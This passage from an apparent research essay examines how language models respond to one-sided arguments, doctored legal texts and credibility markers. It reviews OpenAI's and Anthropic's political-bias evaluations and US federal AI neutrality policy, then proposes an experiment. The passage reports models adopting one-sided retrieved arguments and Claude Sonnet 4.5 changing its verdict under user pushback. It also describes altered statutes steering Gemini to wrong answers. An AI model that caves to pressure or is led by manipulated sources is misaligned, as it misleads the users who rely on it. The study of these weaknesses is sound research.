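Qwen3-32B almost always adopted the one-sided argument it read, even though its verdict was consistent without one. Gemini did so 7% of the time, which could be ordinary variation, since it departed from its usual verdict about 8% of the time without an argument. A search that returns only one side of a dispute would therefore affect these two models very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the argument when it came alone but changed its verdict in more than half of cases when a user presented the argument as a reply to that verdict.

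Molfetta and colleagues changed the legal texts themselves. They wrote 1,127 four-option questions about how one EU law affects another, for instance by repealing it. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% correctly from memory and 97.5% when given the relevant laws. When the researchers altered details such as dates and exceptions to point towards a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 14.0%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the altered texts led the model to particular wrong answers rather than just confusing it.

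They describe this as excessive deference to authority. The models were allowed to discount misleading material but had little means of spotting it, and a lawyer handed a doctored statute might also be fooled. The experiment changed what the documents said but not how authoritative they looked, so it can't distinguish trust in an official-looking text from ordinary reading.

### How AI companies test for political balance

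Policy disputes rarely produce even a split court ruling that a model's answer could be scored against, so AI companies mostly grade how the answer treats each side instead.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Answers score higher if they dismiss the user's view, amplify it, present political opinions as the model's own, cover one side more than the other, or refuse to answer without good reason.

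The two older models scored 0.138 and 0.107 at their worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones, produced more bias. OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Most of those conversations had nothing to do with politics, so the figure doesn't measure how often political answers are slanted. Edwards (2025) argued in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* that the company's talk of objectivity doesn't match what its paper describes. Most of the grading does concern the model's manner towards the user rather than the accuracy of its claims.

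Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One pair approaches healthcare policy from the Democratic and the Republican side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refuses.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views |
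|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | not stated |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | not stated |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% |

Anthropic used its own model to grade its own products, although GPT-5's judgments of even-handedness matched that model's 92% of the time. The Claude models also had standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini did not. Those instructions may have raised Claude's scores, but Gemini ranked first without them. The figures in the last column are low partly because many prompts asked for a persuasive essay or a funny story, where a counterargument would be out of place.

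Users' impressions are another possible measure. Harrison (2025) reports on a study co-written by Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. This agreement makes the perception harder to dismiss as partisanship, but it can't establish that any particular claim was wrong.

These evaluations don't test what happens when a model reads an advocacy page. OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation, and Anthropic graded single replies to short prompts. A model could get full marks for even-handedness by writing equally good essays for and against the $20 wage, and still state Tillbrook's 90,000 figure as fact in one of them.

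### When balance misleads

People often object that aiming for even-handedness can misrepresent questions the evidence has settled. Suppose one prompt asks what research supports the claim that vaccines cause autism, and its partner asks what research supports the claim that they don't. Honest answers would present much stronger evidence for the second claim. A grader looking for similar strength of evidence on both sides would give those answers lower scores, and a model trained on that grader's scores would learn to make the weak case look stronger.

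Anthropic and OpenAI both have written standards meant to stop models from stating disputed claims as settled. Anthropic wants several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and factual accuracy on every topic. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Exempting settled questions is sensible, but the grader must then decide which questions are settled, and that may be the very thing in dispute. Advocates can benefit from a mistake in either direction. Tillbrook wants its forecast to look settled, while a company whose product is harmful would prefer the evidence of harm to look contested.

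It helps to divide a question into parts. The current minimum wage is a matter of record, so a model should state it plainly. The number of jobs a $20 wage would eliminate is uncertain, so the model should give a range and say who estimated it. Whether higher pay is worth some lost jobs depends on values, and the model can set out the considerations without choosing a side. A single balance score for the whole answer would hide a failure in any of these parts.

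President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs US federal agencies to buy only language models developed to follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The truth-seeking principle requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so its idea of neutrality is politically contested.

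The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out contract terms under which agencies may, for some uses, ask vendors for the results of bias tests, such as paired political prompts, and for the instructions that tell a model how to respond when reliable information is contradictory. The memorandum sets no passing score and doesn't define when information counts as contradictory. A vendor could therefore comply by describing its instructions, even if its model is no less confident when sources disagree. The Department of Energy (2026) has since issued its own notice on applying the memorandum.

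### The experiment that would test credibility markers

None of these studies changes a badge, byline or institutional name on an advocacy page about a disputed legal or policy question and then measures the model's confidence. Suttle and Lillis varied the arguments instead, and Molfetta and colleagues varied the law. The earlier experiments on names and titles used birthdays, exam questions and academic papers. ConflictingQA used disputed questions, but its researchers removed the publishers' names.

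An experiment could fill this gap with 100 questions, half settled and half unsettled. Legal questions are convenient because splits between appeals courts are public record. The experiment could pair a question the Supreme Court has decided with an open one in the same area of law. For policy questions, a panel of experts with different political views would have to agree in advance on which are settled.

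The researchers would write one page for each side of every question and produce each page in six versions. One version would have no marker. Four would each add one marker: a "reviewed by" badge, an expert byline, an institute's name or a list of references. The sixth would add only a neutral line, like the control edit in ConflictingQA. Each version would be attributed to two invented publishers, one that campaigns on the question and one that doesn't, each described in a sentence. For 100 questions, that makes 2,400 pages. With five wordings of each question and ten answers to each wording, a model would give 120,000 answers, well within the scale of existing experiments.

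In the retrieval part, the model would read one page, answer freely, and then give a probability that the page's main claim is true. People who didn't know which version the model had read would record whether the answer stated the claim as fact, attributed it or mentioned the opposing view. In a separate session, the model would choose which page looked more trustworthy, because it could recognise a marker without using it. A smaller set of trials would add a page from the other side, because a marker might matter more when sources disagree.

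The main result would be a simple difference:

marker effect = P(claim | page with marker) − P(claim | same page without marker)

The evidence on the two pages is identical, so researchers can measure how much certainty the marker added even though the disputed claim has no agreed answer.

They would still need to decide how large an effect is reasonable. Suppose the model assigns a claim a 60% probability without the badge, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If badges are 1.2 times as common on pages whose claims are true as on pages whose claims are false, Bayes' rule raises the odds to 1.8 to 1, or about 64%. A rise to 72% would mean the model was giving the badge too much weight. If the rise were equally large on the campaigning publisher's page, the model would also be failing to account for the publisher's interest. Because the settled questions have known answers, Brier scores on them can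 also show whether a marker makes the model more or less accurate.

The training part would use an open model and ask the questions with no page supplied. Training a new copy for every combination would be expensive, but researchers could train one copy on all 100 questions at once, with the marker assigned at random to one side of each. Repeating this with several copies and different random assignments would reduce the influence of chance. The researchers would write varied documents for both sides and train separate copies on, say, 100, 500 and 2,000 documents per side, since a marker's effect could disappear once repetition has made a claim convincing. They would also place the marker inside a sentence in some documents and on its own line in others, then run the documents with the marker on its own line through the text extractors that developers use. If such a marker affects the model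 only when the researchers keep it in the text by hand, it probably has little effect in ordinary pretraining.
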